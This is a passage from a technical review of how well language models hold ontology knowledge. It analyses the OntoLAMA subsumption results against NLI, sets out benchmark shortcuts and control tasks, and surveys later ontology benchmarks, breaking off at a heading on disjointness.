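Without training examples, the large model scored about four points lower on complex questions than on atomic ones in both FoodOn and GO, which fits the observation by He et al. that complex questions are generally harder. The base model, also without examples, did not show this pattern, scoring 1.3 points higher on FoodOn's complex questions and close to 49% on both kinds from GO.

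The difference between atomic and complex questions is clearer after some training. At K = 8, the large model scored 75.3% on GO's atomic questions and 64.2% on its complex ones. By K = 128 the difference had shrunk to less than a point, and with full training the score was higher on the complex questions. On FoodOn, the score on complex questions stayed lower throughout, but the full training set there has only 3,754 questions. So RoBERTa could learn to judge complex concepts, and mainly needed more examples.

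Complexity may be only part of the reason. About half of the negatives in the atomic sets are soft, which makes them easy to reject once a model has learned to look for related names. The complex sets have no soft negatives.

Subject matter had less effect than one might expect. In the zero-shot setting, both models did best on the general vocabulary of Schema.org, followed by FoodOn, DOID and GO. But for the large model the first three are only about two points apart, well within the spread across prompts. Only GO scored clearly lower, and He and colleagues had expected such a specialised ontology to be the hardest.

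A few examples changed this order. At K = 32, the large model scored 92.3% on DOID, its best result on any test at that stage, including biMNLI. He and colleagues write that this surprised them. Schema.org had by then become the lowest-scoring of the four atomic sets. A version of RoBERTa trained on biomedical text showed the same pattern more strongly, scoring about 50% on DOID and GO at K = 0 and over 93% on the atomic questions from both at K = 32.

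These results are for models from 2019 and don't show how well current models perform. Some ontology questions are still hard for newer models. *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI* (Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) reports zero-shot scores of 41.1% to 76.8% for six recent models on a harder kind of question, with several complex concepts to choose from, where guessing would score 25%.

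### What He and colleagues concluded

The abstract states that language models "encode relatively less background knowledge" of subsumption inference than of traditional NLI, but improve significantly when given a few samples. In discussing the results, He and colleagues add the condition "under our prompt settings". They also admit that they may not have found a prompt that works across different kinds of knowledge, or that each kind may need its own prompt. *DeepOnto* (2023), a later article on the software, emphasizes the improvement, which they take as a sign that language models can help build ontologies without excessive training resources.

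He and colleagues concluded more than they measured. Two RoBERTa models, given six prompts and no examples, answered a larger share of biMNLI questions correctly than of subsumption questions. The conclusion of "less background knowledge" follows only if the prompts draw out what the models know equally well on both tests, and the two tests need similar amounts of knowledge for the same score. In the thesis, He describes the zero-shot setting as a test of a model's "intrinsic knowledge", and a later chapter cites the study as evidence of "limited hierarchical knowledge". This last claim is stronger still, because it describes the models' knowledge without comparing it with their knowledge of NLI.

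The results after training make it harder to infer knowledge from accuracy. At K = 32, RoBERTa-base scored 89.0% on DOID and 78.8% on biMNLI, though it is unlikely to have known more about the classification of diseases than about everyday English. The examples can't have taught it much about diseases either, because the 64 training questions contain at most 128 of DOID's 11,157 concepts, yet its accuracy on the 11,314 test questions rose by more than 35 points. Either the model already had much of the knowledge it needed and the zero-shot prompts failed to bring it out, or the examples taught it a way to tell positive from negative pairs that requires little knowledge of diseases. Even word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, reached 70.8% on DOID at K = 128 but only 52.1% on biMNLI.

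## Does the gap show missing knowledge or a difference between the tests?

The zero-shot gap is weak evidence that RoBERTa knew less about ontologies than about the subjects of NLI questions. The prompts probably suited NLI better, and each test contains clues that can lead a model to the right answer without the knowledge being tested. The scores after training may overstate what RoBERTa knew about ontologies, because a model could learn some of OntoLAMA's clues from very few examples.

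### What a zero-shot score can hide

He and colleagues also tested a version of RoBERTa-large trained on medical abstracts, journal articles and clinical notes. Its vocabulary of word pieces came from the abstracts. This model should know more about diseases and genes than the ordinary one, but without examples it did no better than guessing. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Test | Model | K=0 | K=4 | K=32 | K=128 |
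|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOID, atomic | ordinary | 59.8 | 74.0 | 92.3 | 93.4 |
| DOID, atomic | biomedical | 49.7 | 64.8 | 94.7 | 96.3 |
| GO, atomic | ordinary | 54.6 | 67.6 | 87.7 | 91.0 |
| GO, atomic | biomedical | 50.1 | 66.2 | 93.5 | 95.2 |
| GO, complex | ordinary | 50.4 | 56.9 | 81.6 | 90.2 |
| GO, complex | biomedical | 50.0 | 50.0 | 73.5 | 90.5 |

The biomedical model's low zero-shot accuracy probably reflects failed prompts rather than missing knowledge. On questions about diseases, it scored below the ordinary model zero-shot but above it after 64 training questions, which are probably too few to teach it much about diseases. On GO's complex questions, the standard deviation of its accuracy across the six prompts was 0.0 points. Random guesses on 9,040 questions would vary by about half a point, so the model probably gave the same answer to almost every question. A model that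 always answers "Yes" scores exactly 50% on a balanced test, however much it knows.

Such a model may still be able to tell true pairs from false ones. Suppose it gives "Yes" a probability of 0.9 for every true subsumption and 0.8 for every false one. Its accuracy is 50% with a cut-off of 0.5, but would be 100% with a cut-off of 0.85. A measure of how well the model ranks the pairs would show this, but He and colleagues report only accuracy.

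A high zero-shot score is therefore more informative than a low one. Petroni and colleagues had called their LAMA scores a lower bound, and *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?* (2024) found that models hold more facts than the best single template reveals. Two lower bounds can't settle a comparison, because the true value behind the lower score may still be the higher one.

The prompts also favored biMNLI, because He and colleagues took their templates and label words from NLI studies. They describe trying only one other wording for ontologies.

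The zero-shot comparison does matter in practice, because someone who simply asks a model a question gets only the knowledge that the question draws out. In that sense, RoBERTa did provide less knowledge about ontologies. Prompts also can't explain every result in the table. At K = 32, the biomedical model was ahead on both atomic sets but eight points behind on GO's complex questions. Its familiarity with the terms evidently didn't carry over immediately to phrases built from them.

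### Unlocking knowledge or learning the test

The examples may have helped RoBERTa use knowledge it already had, or they may have taught it regularities in the questions. Evidence from a much simpler system suggests the second explanation.

He and colleagues also gave the same questions to a simple classifier, logistic regression on word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles. At K = 128, it scored 73.0% on Schema.org, 70.8% on DOID, 71.4% on FoodOn's atomic questions and 66.3% on GO's. On complex questions, it scored 63.8% for FoodOn and 66.4% for GO. It scored 52.1% on biMNLI. They note that RoBERTa-large needed only four examples per answer to do about as well, and conclude that word2vec doesn't easily capture the patterns in the questions. Still, the classifier scored 14 to 23 points above guessing on the ontology questions and only two points above on biMNLI, so OntoLAMA contains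 something easy to learn that biMNLI has much less of.

One candidate is how broad the hypothesis is. A broad FoodOn concept with 1,000 concepts below it is the hypothesis in 1,000 positive pairs. FoodOn's roughly 240,000 soft negatives come from about 31,000 concepts, so an average concept is the hypothesis in only about eight of them, and sibling pairs probably add a similar number. A model that labeled every pair with this broad hypothesis as positive would be right more than 95% of the time without using the premise.

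In research on *hypernymy*, the is-a relation between words, this behaviour is called *lexical memorisation*. As *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method* (2016) explains, a classifier that has seen (dog, animal), (cat, animal) and (cow, animal) as positive pairs may accept any pair ending in "animal". Shwartz, Santus and Schlechtweg demonstrated this in *Hypernyms under Siege* (2016) with word2vec and logistic regression, which the OntoLAMA baseline also uses. Their classifier separated true is-a pairs from random ones almost perfectly, with an average precision of 0.995 out of 1 among its 100 highest-ranked pairs. They then added 139 false pairs, such as (rifle, animal) and (salmon, weapon). The classifier accepted 121 of them, and its precision fell to 0.575.

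The arithmetic of logistic regression explains the failure. If the classifier receives the two vectors **c** and **d** side by side, the score for "yes" is

**a** · **c** + **b** · **d** + e

where **a**, **b** and e are the weights it has learned. The premise and the hypothesis contribute separately. If "animal" scores higher than "weapon" when the premise is "salmon", it also scores higher when the premise is "rifle", by exactly the same amount. The same is true if the classifier receives the difference between the vectors. If He and colleagues combined their vectors in either way, their baseline reached 73% without being able to judge whether two concepts belong together.

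Memorising words is only part of the explanation, however. When Shwartz and colleagues used different words for training and testing, performance did not fall dramatically. They suggest that a classifier learns which regions of the vector space contain broad terms, so after training on "device" it also accepts "appliance". RoBERTa could learn to recognise broad concepts in the same way from a few dozen OntoLAMA examples, including ones it never saw in training.

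Shared words are another possible clue. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, examined their effect in LAMA and described the general problem as telling "learning" apart from "learning to recall". Instead of writing prompts by hand, they trained the prompt vectors and left BERT itself unchanged. This raised BERT-base's score from 31.1% to 48.6%. It seemed safe to assume that BERT already held the extra facts, since learning where Dante was born shouldn't help a model predict where John Donne was born.

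But the training facts did contain usable patterns. A classifier that only counted words, without using BERT, got 24.6% of the test facts right. It had learned, for instance, that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. Zhong and colleagues therefore classed a fact as "easy" if, after training, either this classifier or a BERT with some or all of its learned parameters erased could predict it, and as "hard" otherwise. Trained prompts beat handwritten ones by 34 points on the easy facts and by about nine on the hard ones. So the training probably both taught patterns and drew out some facts that BERT already held.

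Two of the easy facts are subsumptions: an edible mushroom is a mushroom, and a United States H-class submarine is a submarine. In both, the narrower term includes the broader one, so the question contains its own answer. Many names in an ontology are built this way.

The best evidence that the OntoLAMA examples also helped models use knowledge they already had comes from the two versions of RoBERTa-large. With the same number of examples (K = 32), the biomedical version scored 2.4 points higher than the ordinary one on DOID and 5.8 points higher on GO's atomic questions. This advantage must come from its earlier training, through either the facts in the training text or a vocabulary that handles biomedical names better. The ordinary version also scored 20 to 25 points higher than word2vec on the atomic sets at K = 128, though part of that lead may come from being better at finding clues.

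A learning curve that levels off is not decisive evidence that a model already had the knowledge. *Inside-Out* (2025) trained a classifier to detect facts that a model holds internally, using questions that shared no facts with the test. The classifier did about as well with 1,000 questions as with 2,000, as one would expect if the questions only taught it how to read out stored knowledge. RoBERTa-large levelled off similarly on DOID, rising only from 92.3% to 93.4% between K = 32 and K = 128, but a model that had learned a shortcut could also level off this way.

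A shortcut can also draw on some of the knowledge being tested. Recognising "arthropathy" as a broad term on the same topic as "arthritis" already requires a good part of the knowledge that the axiom states. OntoLAMA hardly tests whether a model can place arthritis under this term rather than a neighbouring one, such as a term for bone diseases. Arthritis and a term for bone diseases are not siblings, and random sampling rarely produces such pairs. A model could therefore score very well by rejecting the soft negatives as off topic and the hard ones as too narrow, even if it could not place concepts under the right broad term.

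### A control task for subsumption

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a system learns from its training examples. They studied probes, which here are small classifiers that researchers train to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a language model's internal vectors. A probe may succeed because the vectors encode parts of speech or because it learned the task from its training examples.

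Their remedy is a second task with meaningless answers. Each word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs, so a probe can learn the answers only by memorising words. The *selectivity* of a probe is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this *control task*. On vectors from ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5. The network was not meaningfully better on the real task, and its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo because the network could have memorised the answers.

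*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, still presents control tasks as the baseline for probes. But a control task that gives each pair a random label would be useless for subsumption inference. No model could predict the random labels of unseen test pairs, so any model would score about 50%. The control labels need a structure that a model could exploit.

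*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to choose one. The researchers used probes to predict which of a model's internal states would lead to success on a task. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. As a control, they gave all the states at one position the same random label. In OntoLAMA the likely giveaway is the hypothesis, so a control task could work like this:

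1. Draw "yes" or "no" at random for every concept that occurs as a hypothesis.
2. Relabel each training and test question according to its hypothesis, whatever the premise.
3. Train RoBERTa on the new labels exactly as on the real ones, and subtract its control accuracy from its real accuracy.

If a share s of the test questions have a hypothesis that also occurs in training, the best score a model can expect on the control is

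s + (1 − s) / 2

because it can only guess on the rest. For s = 0.8 that is 90%. With full training, a control score near this ceiling would show that RoBERTa can memorise thousands of concepts, and that its 98% on the real questions need not reflect anything it knew before.

At K = 32 few hypotheses recur, so the control score would stay near 50% even if RoBERTa had learned to answer yes to every broad-sounding name. A better check there is to pair each hypothesis with equal numbers of premises that entail it and premises that don't. "It is an arthropathy" would be paired with "It is an arthritis" in one question and "It is a hepatitis" in another, and a model that used only the hypothesis would score 50%. The chain-of-thought researchers made a similar comparison by shuffling the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat their shuffled counterparts, so they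 detected more than position.

Neither control deals with words shared by the premise and hypothesis. To control for those, one could use a method from Zhong and colleagues and replace the vectors that represent individual words in RoBERTa with random ones. A word that occurs in both premise and hypothesis would still get the same vector, so the model could learn to detect the repetition, but the vectors would carry no information about what the words mean. Any score above 50% would then come from patterns in the questions.

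*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the use of random labels as a control. Its probe, a trained prompt, scored 74.48% on random parts of speech. This made it look like the least selective of the probes, although other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper argues that the control misleads because it assumes a model's vectors contain nothing that helps predict random labels. That assumption is even less safe for OntoLAMA, which trains RoBERTa itself rather than a separate probe. Balanced hypotheses and random word vectors would therefore be easier to interpret than a random-label score alone.

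### Clues in the NLI questions

The people who wrote the NLI hypotheses left clues to the correct labels in them. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on hypotheses without their premises. It got 69.0% of SNLI's test questions and about 55% of MNLI's development questions right, though the task should be impossible without the premise. Always choosing the most common of the three labels would have scored about 35%. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, got similar results, 67% and about 53%, with a simpler classifier.

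Gururangan and colleagues traced the clues to the workers' habits. An easy way to write a false sentence is to negate a true one, so words such as "nobody", "never" and "nothing" point to contradiction. To write a sentence that must be true, workers often used a more general word, such as "animal" for a dog. Some just deleted words from the premise. In SNLI, 8.8% of entailed hypotheses consist entirely of words from the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses. NLI models of the time benefited from these clues. One scored 87.6% on the MNLI questions that the hypothesis-only program had got right and 64.1% on those the program had got wrong.

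Replacing the workers with language models doesn't solve the problem. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), three language models wrote hypotheses for part of SNLI, and hypothesis-only classifiers scored between 86% and 96%.

These clues may not have helped RoBERTa in the zero-shot setting, because the classifiers learned them from hundreds of thousands of labelled questions and RoBERTa had seen none. But the template may have helped. The blank that RoBERTa fills comes just before the hypothesis, and "No, they never went" is more natural in ordinary English than "Yes, they never went". So RoBERTa may have favoured "No" before negated hypotheses because it had learned how people write. This couldn't help with OntoLAMA's atomic questions, because their hypotheses all have the form "it is a D".

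Dropping the neutral class would make this clue more useful, since contradictions make up half of biMNLI but only a third of MNLI. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022) found that a RoBERTa model trained on MNLI did best on contradictions in two test sets full of negation, and attributes this to the same bias in the training data. But Gururangan and colleagues point out that even the most telling words are not very frequent, and word2vec learned almost nothing from 256 biMNLI examples. The clue probably explains only part of the gap.

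The published hypothesis-only scores are for a task with three possible answers, so they don't show how well the method would work on biMNLI, which has two. Running the six prompts again without the premises would test this directly and take little compute. If RoBERTa-large still scored 60%, more than half of its 18.7-point lead over guessing would not be due to inference.

Removing the neutral class probably also makes biMNLI easier. Neutral hypotheses are often plausible but unsupported, like the one about the lacto-vegetarian who loves cheese, and a model that chooses only between entailment and contradiction never has to reject them. *Not another Negation Benchmark* uses a different two-answer version, which counts both neutral pairs and contradictions as "not entailment". This is closer to subsumption inference, where the question is whether D follows from C, not whether D is impossible.

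### Remembered hypotheses

A model can also answer an NLI question from memory. McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, using LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B. They included four examples in each prompt because the models did poorly without them. In one question, the premise "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" entails the hypothesis "George Bush is a politician from Texas", but "George Bush resided in Texas" does not. McKenna and colleagues swapped premises in this way throughout their test set, so that almost none of the hypotheses still followed. They also asked each model whether each hypothesis was true on its own. When a model answered yes, it was about twice as likely to answer, wrongly, that the hypothesis followed from the new premise.

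They call this *attestation bias*, because the model tends to accept conclusions that are attested in its training text. To measure its effect, they split the original questions into those where relying on memory would give the right answer and those where it would give the wrong one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, GPT-3.5 scored 85.0 on the first group and 10.8 on the second. But the size of the effect varies a good deal. On an older set of NLI questions, PaLM scored 87.1 on the first group and 83.4 on the second.

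Names seem to trigger the memory. "India exports tons of rice" entails "India exports rice", and the inference is just as good if Helsinki replaces India and Granny Smith apples replace rice. But when McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with other well-known ones, the share of true entailments that GPT-3.5 recognised fell from 92.3% to 55.3%.

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes attestation bias, which comes from what the model read in pretraining, from the dataset flaws that a hypothesis-only classifier exploits, such as the clues that annotators leave. Cleaning up the dataset would therefore not remove attestation bias.

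In the comparison with ontologies, the NLI score therefore partly measures background knowledge too. When a hypothesis states a real fact, a model may answer correctly because it remembers the fact. It can't do this with OntoLAMA's hypotheses, since "it is an arthropathy" is neither true nor false until one knows what "it" is. If RoBERTa shares the bias, memory may have raised its biMNLI score and widened the gap. But memory can also lower the score when the official answer conflicts with history, as it does for the biMNLI pair about Salt Lake City, which settlers founded only in 1847. Much of MNLI comes from fiction and private telephone calls, which contain little for a model to remember. McKenna and colleagues also worked with far larger models, so the effect on RoBERTa remains a guess.

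In the same experiments, the three models were also 1.6 to 2.0 times as likely to accept a false entailment when the wording of the hypothesis was more common in English than that of the premise. Cheng, Wang and Steedman (2025), in *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference*, explain why favoring more common wording often gives the right answer. A narrow word entails a broader one, as "whisper" entails "talk", and broader words tend to be more common. Among verbs in WordNet, a large lexical database, the broader verb of a pair is on average about three times as common as the narrower one.

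Word frequency is only a weak clue to entailment in MNLI, where Cheng and colleagues found that the verbs in entailed hypotheses were only about 5% more common than those in their premises. OntoLAMA's positive examples always go from a narrower concept to a broader one, so the clue could be much stronger there, at least for everyday vocabulary. In expert ontologies it may mislead, because "arthropathy" is broader than "arthritis" but much rarer, and the same is true of many broad terms that biologists have coined. A model that relied on word frequency would do worse on DOID and GO than on Schema.org, which matches the order of the zero-shot scores. Checking whether RoBERTa's errors fall on pairs with a rarer broad term would help test this explanation.

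Training on NLI questions made the models that Cheng and colleagues tested rely more on word frequency. LLaMA-3-8B originally scored 12 points higher on questions where word frequency suggests the right answer than on the others. After training on one set of inference data, the difference was 23 points.

### Names, phrasing and doubtful negatives

Rare names are more a cause of missing knowledge than an alternative explanation for the gap, since a model that has hardly ever read "ctpase" will know little about CTPases. They also can't explain the whole gap, because RoBERTa-large scored 7.0 points lower on Schema.org than on biMNLI, even though Schema.org uses fairly ordinary words.

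Awkward phrasing is a more plausible explanation for the results on the complex questions. The verbaliser turns one formula into "concentration of something that is characteristic of some fucose that is part of some ...", which would be hard to follow even for a biologist. RoBERTa-large eventually reached 98.8% on GO's complex questions, so it could handle such phrases after enough training, but that doesn't show how well it handled them at the start. To find out, someone would have to rewrite a sample of the questions in natural English and run the same prompts on both versions.

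Wrong labels among the negatives can hardly matter much. If a share e of all labels were wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of a would appear to have an accuracy of

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

With full training, RoBERTa-large matched 98.7% of the labels on FoodOn's atomic questions, which would be very unlikely if more than about 2% of the labels were wrong at random. If 2% were wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of 60% would measure 59.6%. Systematic errors could be more common, because a model can learn to reproduce them, but there is no sign of enough of them to produce gaps of seven points or more.

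Overlapping concepts, such as frozen food and organic food, are more of a concern because the template's expected answer is "No", while a sensible reader would say "not necessarily".

### Controls for a fair comparison

Researchers have already used most of the necessary controls, but on separate tests.

| Control | What it would rule out | Where researchers have used it |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing or training prompts for each test separately | Prompts that happen to suit one test | McKenna and colleagues, on NLI; Zhong and colleagues, on LAMA |
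| Deleting the premise | Clues in the hypothesis | Poliak and colleagues, and Gururangan and colleagues, on NLI |
| Adding false pairs with broad hypotheses | A habit of accepting broad concepts | Shwartz and colleagues, on pairs of words |
| Using different concepts for training and testing | Memorised concepts | Shwartz and colleagues, on pairs of words |
| Random labels, or a model with erased parameters | Answers learned from the examples | Hewitt and Liang, on parts of speech; Zhong and colleagues, on LAMA |
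| Swapping in an unrelated premise | Answers from memory | McKenna and colleagues, on NLI |

Of these studies, only the one by He and colleagues compares subsumption inference with NLI. They used nearly the same procedure for both but did not apply the controls in the table.

Even with these controls, the questions would still differ in subject and style. One way to address this is to write both kinds of question in the same form. A subsumption from DOID can become an ordinary NLI pair, such as "The patient has arthritis" and "The patient has an arthropathy". An everyday pair in the same form would be "The boy has a dog" and "The boy has an animal". Both sets could use the same rule for negatives, with each hypothesis appearing equally often in true and false pairs. If prompts were chosen separately for each set and a model still did worse on the ontology pairs, missing knowledge would be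 the most likely explanation.

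## Which kinds of formal knowledge do models hold, and which do they lack?

Models much larger than RoBERTa are good at picking out a concept's written definition and, at least in familiar subjects, at recognising when one class in an ontology falls under another. They are poor at listing an ontology's constraints on relations, naming its disjoint classes and recalling the codes it gives to concepts. This weakness comes partly from missing knowledge and partly from how researchers set and scored the questions.

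### Class hierarchies

The OntoURL benchmark covers several kinds of formal knowledge. Zhang and colleagues generated its 58,981 questions from 40 ontologies in eight fields, including medicine, law and finance, and tested 20 open models. In nine of the 15 tasks the model chooses among four options, in one it answers true or false, and in five it writes text such as a definition or a list of triples. For eleven of the tasks, the table shows the zero-shot results of Qwen2.5-72B, the best model overall, and the range across the 16 models in the main comparison.

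| Task | Measure | Qwen2.5-72B | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated relation between classes | accuracy, % | 92.6 | 84.4–94.1 |
| Inferred relation between classes | accuracy, % | 92.1 | 64.2–92.1 |
| Stated class of an individual | accuracy, % | 92.6 | 81.4–92.6 |
| Inferred class of an individual | accuracy, % | 77.5 | 53.1–77.5 |
| Definition of a class | accuracy, % | 89.1 | 74.1–89.1 |
| Domain of a relation | accuracy, % | 84.3 | 61.6–84.3 |
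| Description logic, true or false | accuracy, % | 68.4 | 51.1–68.9 |
| Writing a definition | ROUGE-L, % | 6.0 | 5.6–10.3 |
| Building a class hierarchy | F1, % | 0.1 | 0.1–1.6 |
| Linking classes by relations | F1, % | 0.0 | 0.0–0.2 |
| Writing constraints on relations | F1, % | 1.0 | 0.0–1.5 |

ROUGE-L measures how much of a text's wording matches a reference text. F1 combines precision P, the share of a model's answers that are right, with recall R, the share of the right answers that the model found:

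F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Qwen2.5-72B recognised nearly all the class relations that the ontologies state, and scored only half a point lower on relations that a reasoner had to infer. Its score fell to 77.5% when it had to infer the class of an individual thing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that performance deteriorates when a model has to reason across several relations, but inferring a relation between classes also takes several steps.

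The expected answers may matter more. One question concerns Pajubá, a coded slang of LGBT communities in Brazil. The correct answer is "multi-organism behavior", its category in an ontology of gender and sexuality, and one of the wrong options is "leather subculture". Someone who knows what Pajubá is could easily miss such an abstract answer.

The true-or-false questions test logic more than background knowledge. In one, the model must decide whether something could have no framework agreement among its contract award criteria and also have three. It can correctly answer no without knowing what a framework agreement is. Guessing would give 50%. The smallest Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, scored 67.9%, practically the same as the largest.

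Even the high scores on class relations may overstate what models know, because many wrong options are easy to reject. For "regulation of leukocyte differentiation", for example, the right answer is "regulation of hemopoiesis". Leukocytes are white blood cells, and hemopoiesis is the formation of blood. Two of the three wrong options are malformations, one of a gland and one of the brain.

In *Are Large Language Models a Good Replacement of Taxonomies?*, Sun, Xin and colleagues (2024) set harder questions. They took ten taxonomies, which are hierarchies of is-a relations without an ontology's other axioms, and asked 18 models whether one class is a type of another. In the hard version, every wrong parent is a sibling of the right one, so a model must distinguish between closely related classes, which OntoLAMA hardly tests. Models could answer "I don't know", which counts against their accuracy.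 The table gives percentages for the hard questions, and its fourth column shows GPT-4's correct answers as a share of the questions it did answer.

| Taxonomy | GPT-4, accuracy | GPT-4, "I don't know" | GPT-4, accuracy when it answered | Llama 3 8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eBay (shopping) | 92.1 | 0.3 | 92.4 | 88.0 |
| Google (shopping) | 85.7 | 1.1 | 86.7 | 77.4 |
| Amazon (shopping) | 80.6 | 5.1 | 84.9 | 78.9 |
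| Schema.org (general) | 73.4 | 19.3 | 91.0 | 78.8 |
| ACM-CCS (computer science) | 70.8 | 1.7 | 72.0 | 66.4 |
| GeoNames (geography) | 65.2 | 0.2 | 65.3 | 66.3 |
| Glottolog (languages) | 62.6 | 15.4 | 74.0 | 60.8 |
| NCBI (living things) | 65.3 | 13.2 | 75.2 | 69.1 |
| ICD-10-CM (diseases) | 91.7 | 0.1 | 91.8 | 87.8 |
| OAE (adverse medical events) | 82.2 | 3.5 | 85.2 | 85.1 |

GPT-4 scored 81% to 92% on shopping categories but only 63% to 71% on computer science, geography, languages and living things. It did better on two other specialist taxonomies, ICD-10-CM and OAE. ICD-10-CM is the American version of the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and Sun and colleagues suggest that it appeared often in training data because insurers and others outside medicine use it. In OAE, the names of narrower classes largely repeat the names of broader ones.

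Accuracy also tended to be lower for specific classes than for general ones. Llama 2 70B scored 80.6% on the Amazon taxonomy as a whole but a little over 70% at its lowest level. In the taxonomy of languages, GPT-4 correctly placed Sinitic under Sino-Tibetan but failed to place Hailu, a dialect, under Hakka Chinese.

In the taxonomy of living things, by contrast, most models improved suddenly at the lowest level, where they had to match a species to its genus, after doing little better than guessing in the middle of the hierarchy. A species' name includes its genus (*Verbascum chaixii* belongs to *Verbascum*), so the name contains the answer.

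These models date from 2023 and 2024. Scores on OntoURL a year later are higher because its questions are easier, so the two studies don't show how much models have improved. OntoURL shows a similar weakness in specialist subjects. Zhang and colleagues compared general models with specialised ones in four fields, and scores were lowest in biology. Models with extra training in biology, medicine, law or finance generally did worse than general ones, even in their own fields.

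### Building a hierarchy

Producing a hierarchy is harder for models than recognising one, but probably by less than the OntoURL scores suggest. In OntoURL, models received a list of classes, often with definitions, and had to write the relations between the classes as triples, and none reached an F1 of 2%.

The instructions called for (subject, predicate, object) triples but did not specify that the predicate had to be "subClassOf". Qwen2.5-32B, which had the highest score, wrote (ilium, isa, endochondral bone) where the answer key has (ilium, subClassOf, endochondral bone). It first listed 15 triples for that question. If "isa" counted as "subClassOf", four of them would match the key, and the list's F1 would rise from zero to just over 25%. A fifth has the right two classes in the wrong order. The other ten use relations such as "part_of", which was a fair response to a request for "all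 relationships between classes".

Two examples of the expected answer raised Qwen2.5-72B's score from 0.1% to 15.1%, and four raised it to 46.5%. Four examples can't have taught it the hierarchies of other ontologies, so at least 46 points of its shortfall came from the answer format. The rest is harder to explain. With four examples the model chose the right class relation 95.0% of the time, so it evidently recognises many relations that it doesn't write down. Smaller models gained less from the examples, with 22.6% for Ministral 8B and 15.0% for Qwen2.5-7B.

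### Definitions

An OntoURL definition question gives the name of a class and four definitions, with the wrong ones taken from sibling classes where possible. For "calyx", the outer ring of a flower, all four options begin with "A collective phyllome structure", and one of the wrong ones describes the ring of petals. A model can't identify the right definition from the topic alone, so Qwen2.5-72B's score of 89.1% on these questions is good evidence that it has learned what the terms mean.

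The low scores for writing definitions are much weaker evidence that the models lack knowledge. FoodOn's official entry for one kind of infant formula is a string of database notes that starts with "SIREN DB annotation" and includes items such as "heat-treated". Ministral 8B defined it as a processed food, fortified with iron, that replaces breast milk. That is a reasonable definition, but it shares few words with the notes, and ROUGE-L measures only shared wording.

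All of these definitions are in English prose, so a model could know them without knowing the logical definitions. OntoLAMA's complex questions come closer to testing knowledge of the logical definitions.

### Constraints on relations

Ontologies also restrict what a relation can connect. The *domain* of a relation is the class its subjects belong to, and the *range* is the class its objects belong to. If capitalOf has the domain City and the range Country, the two axioms are

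∃capitalOf.⊤ ⊑ City

⊤ ⊑ ∀capitalOf.Country

where ⊤ is the concept that contains everything. From the triple (London, capitalOf, UK), a reasoner can then infer that London is a city and the UK a country.

When given four options, Qwen2.5-72B picked the right domain 84.3% of the time, on a set of only 375 questions. It scored higher, 93.4%, on an OntoURL task about inferred constraints. But at least some of those questions state the domains and ranges that the model needs, so they test reading more than background knowledge.

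In *Ontology Learning with LLMs*, Bakker, Di Scala and colleagues (2025) gave twelve models the names of the classes and relations in each of nine ontologies, without definitions, and asked for the axioms, with no options to choose from. The ontologies contain 2,771 axioms of five types. A *subproperty* axiom, for example, states that one relation implies another, as hasMother implies hasParent. The table shows averages over all models, ontologies and prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

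| Axiom type | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subclass | 0.359 | 0.399 | 0.326 |
| Subproperty | 0.106 | 0.109 | 0.102 |
| Disjointness | 0.095 | 0.114 | 0.082 |
| Domain | 0.038 | 0.034 | 0.043 |
| Range | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.021 |

The best models did not score much higher than these averages, which include some small models. OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o4-mini averaged 0.197 and 0.190 over the five types, and GPT-4.1 averaged 0.176.

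Format explains less here than in the hierarchy task. The prompt that asked for all five types at once didn't say whether a domain answer should start with the class or the relation, so some correct answers may have been marked wrong because of their order. The prompts with examples made the order clear. Even if every domain answer without examples had scored zero, the average with examples could have been at most 0.057. Overall, five examples raised F1 from 0.122 to 0.126 when models listed all types at once, and from 0.124 to 0.126 when they listed one type at a time.

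Gaps in the ontologies explain some of the low scores. The Nord Stream ontology has 35 relations but only one domain axiom, so a model that proposed a sensible domain for each one would have a precision of 1/35 and an F1 of at most 0.056. But most of the nine ontologies state a domain for nearly every relation, and models scored badly on those too.

Bakker and colleagues suggest that domains and ranges depend more on context than subclass relations do. For a relation such as "owns", the domain could be Person or a wider class that includes companies, and the name doesn't show which was chosen. In a multiple-choice question, the wider class may not be among the options, which removes the difficulty. That would explain how models can score 84% at choosing a domain but close to zero at listing domains.

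The writing tasks in OntoURL fit this explanation. One question lists 15 classes and 20 relations from a finance ontology, which allow 15 × 20 × 15 = 4,500 possible triples, but the answer key has only four. Scores on this task stayed below 1% even with four examples. Scores were slightly higher for writing out domains and ranges, where Qwen2.5-72B reached 3.0% and Llama 3.3 70B reached 7.9% with four examples.

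### Disjointness

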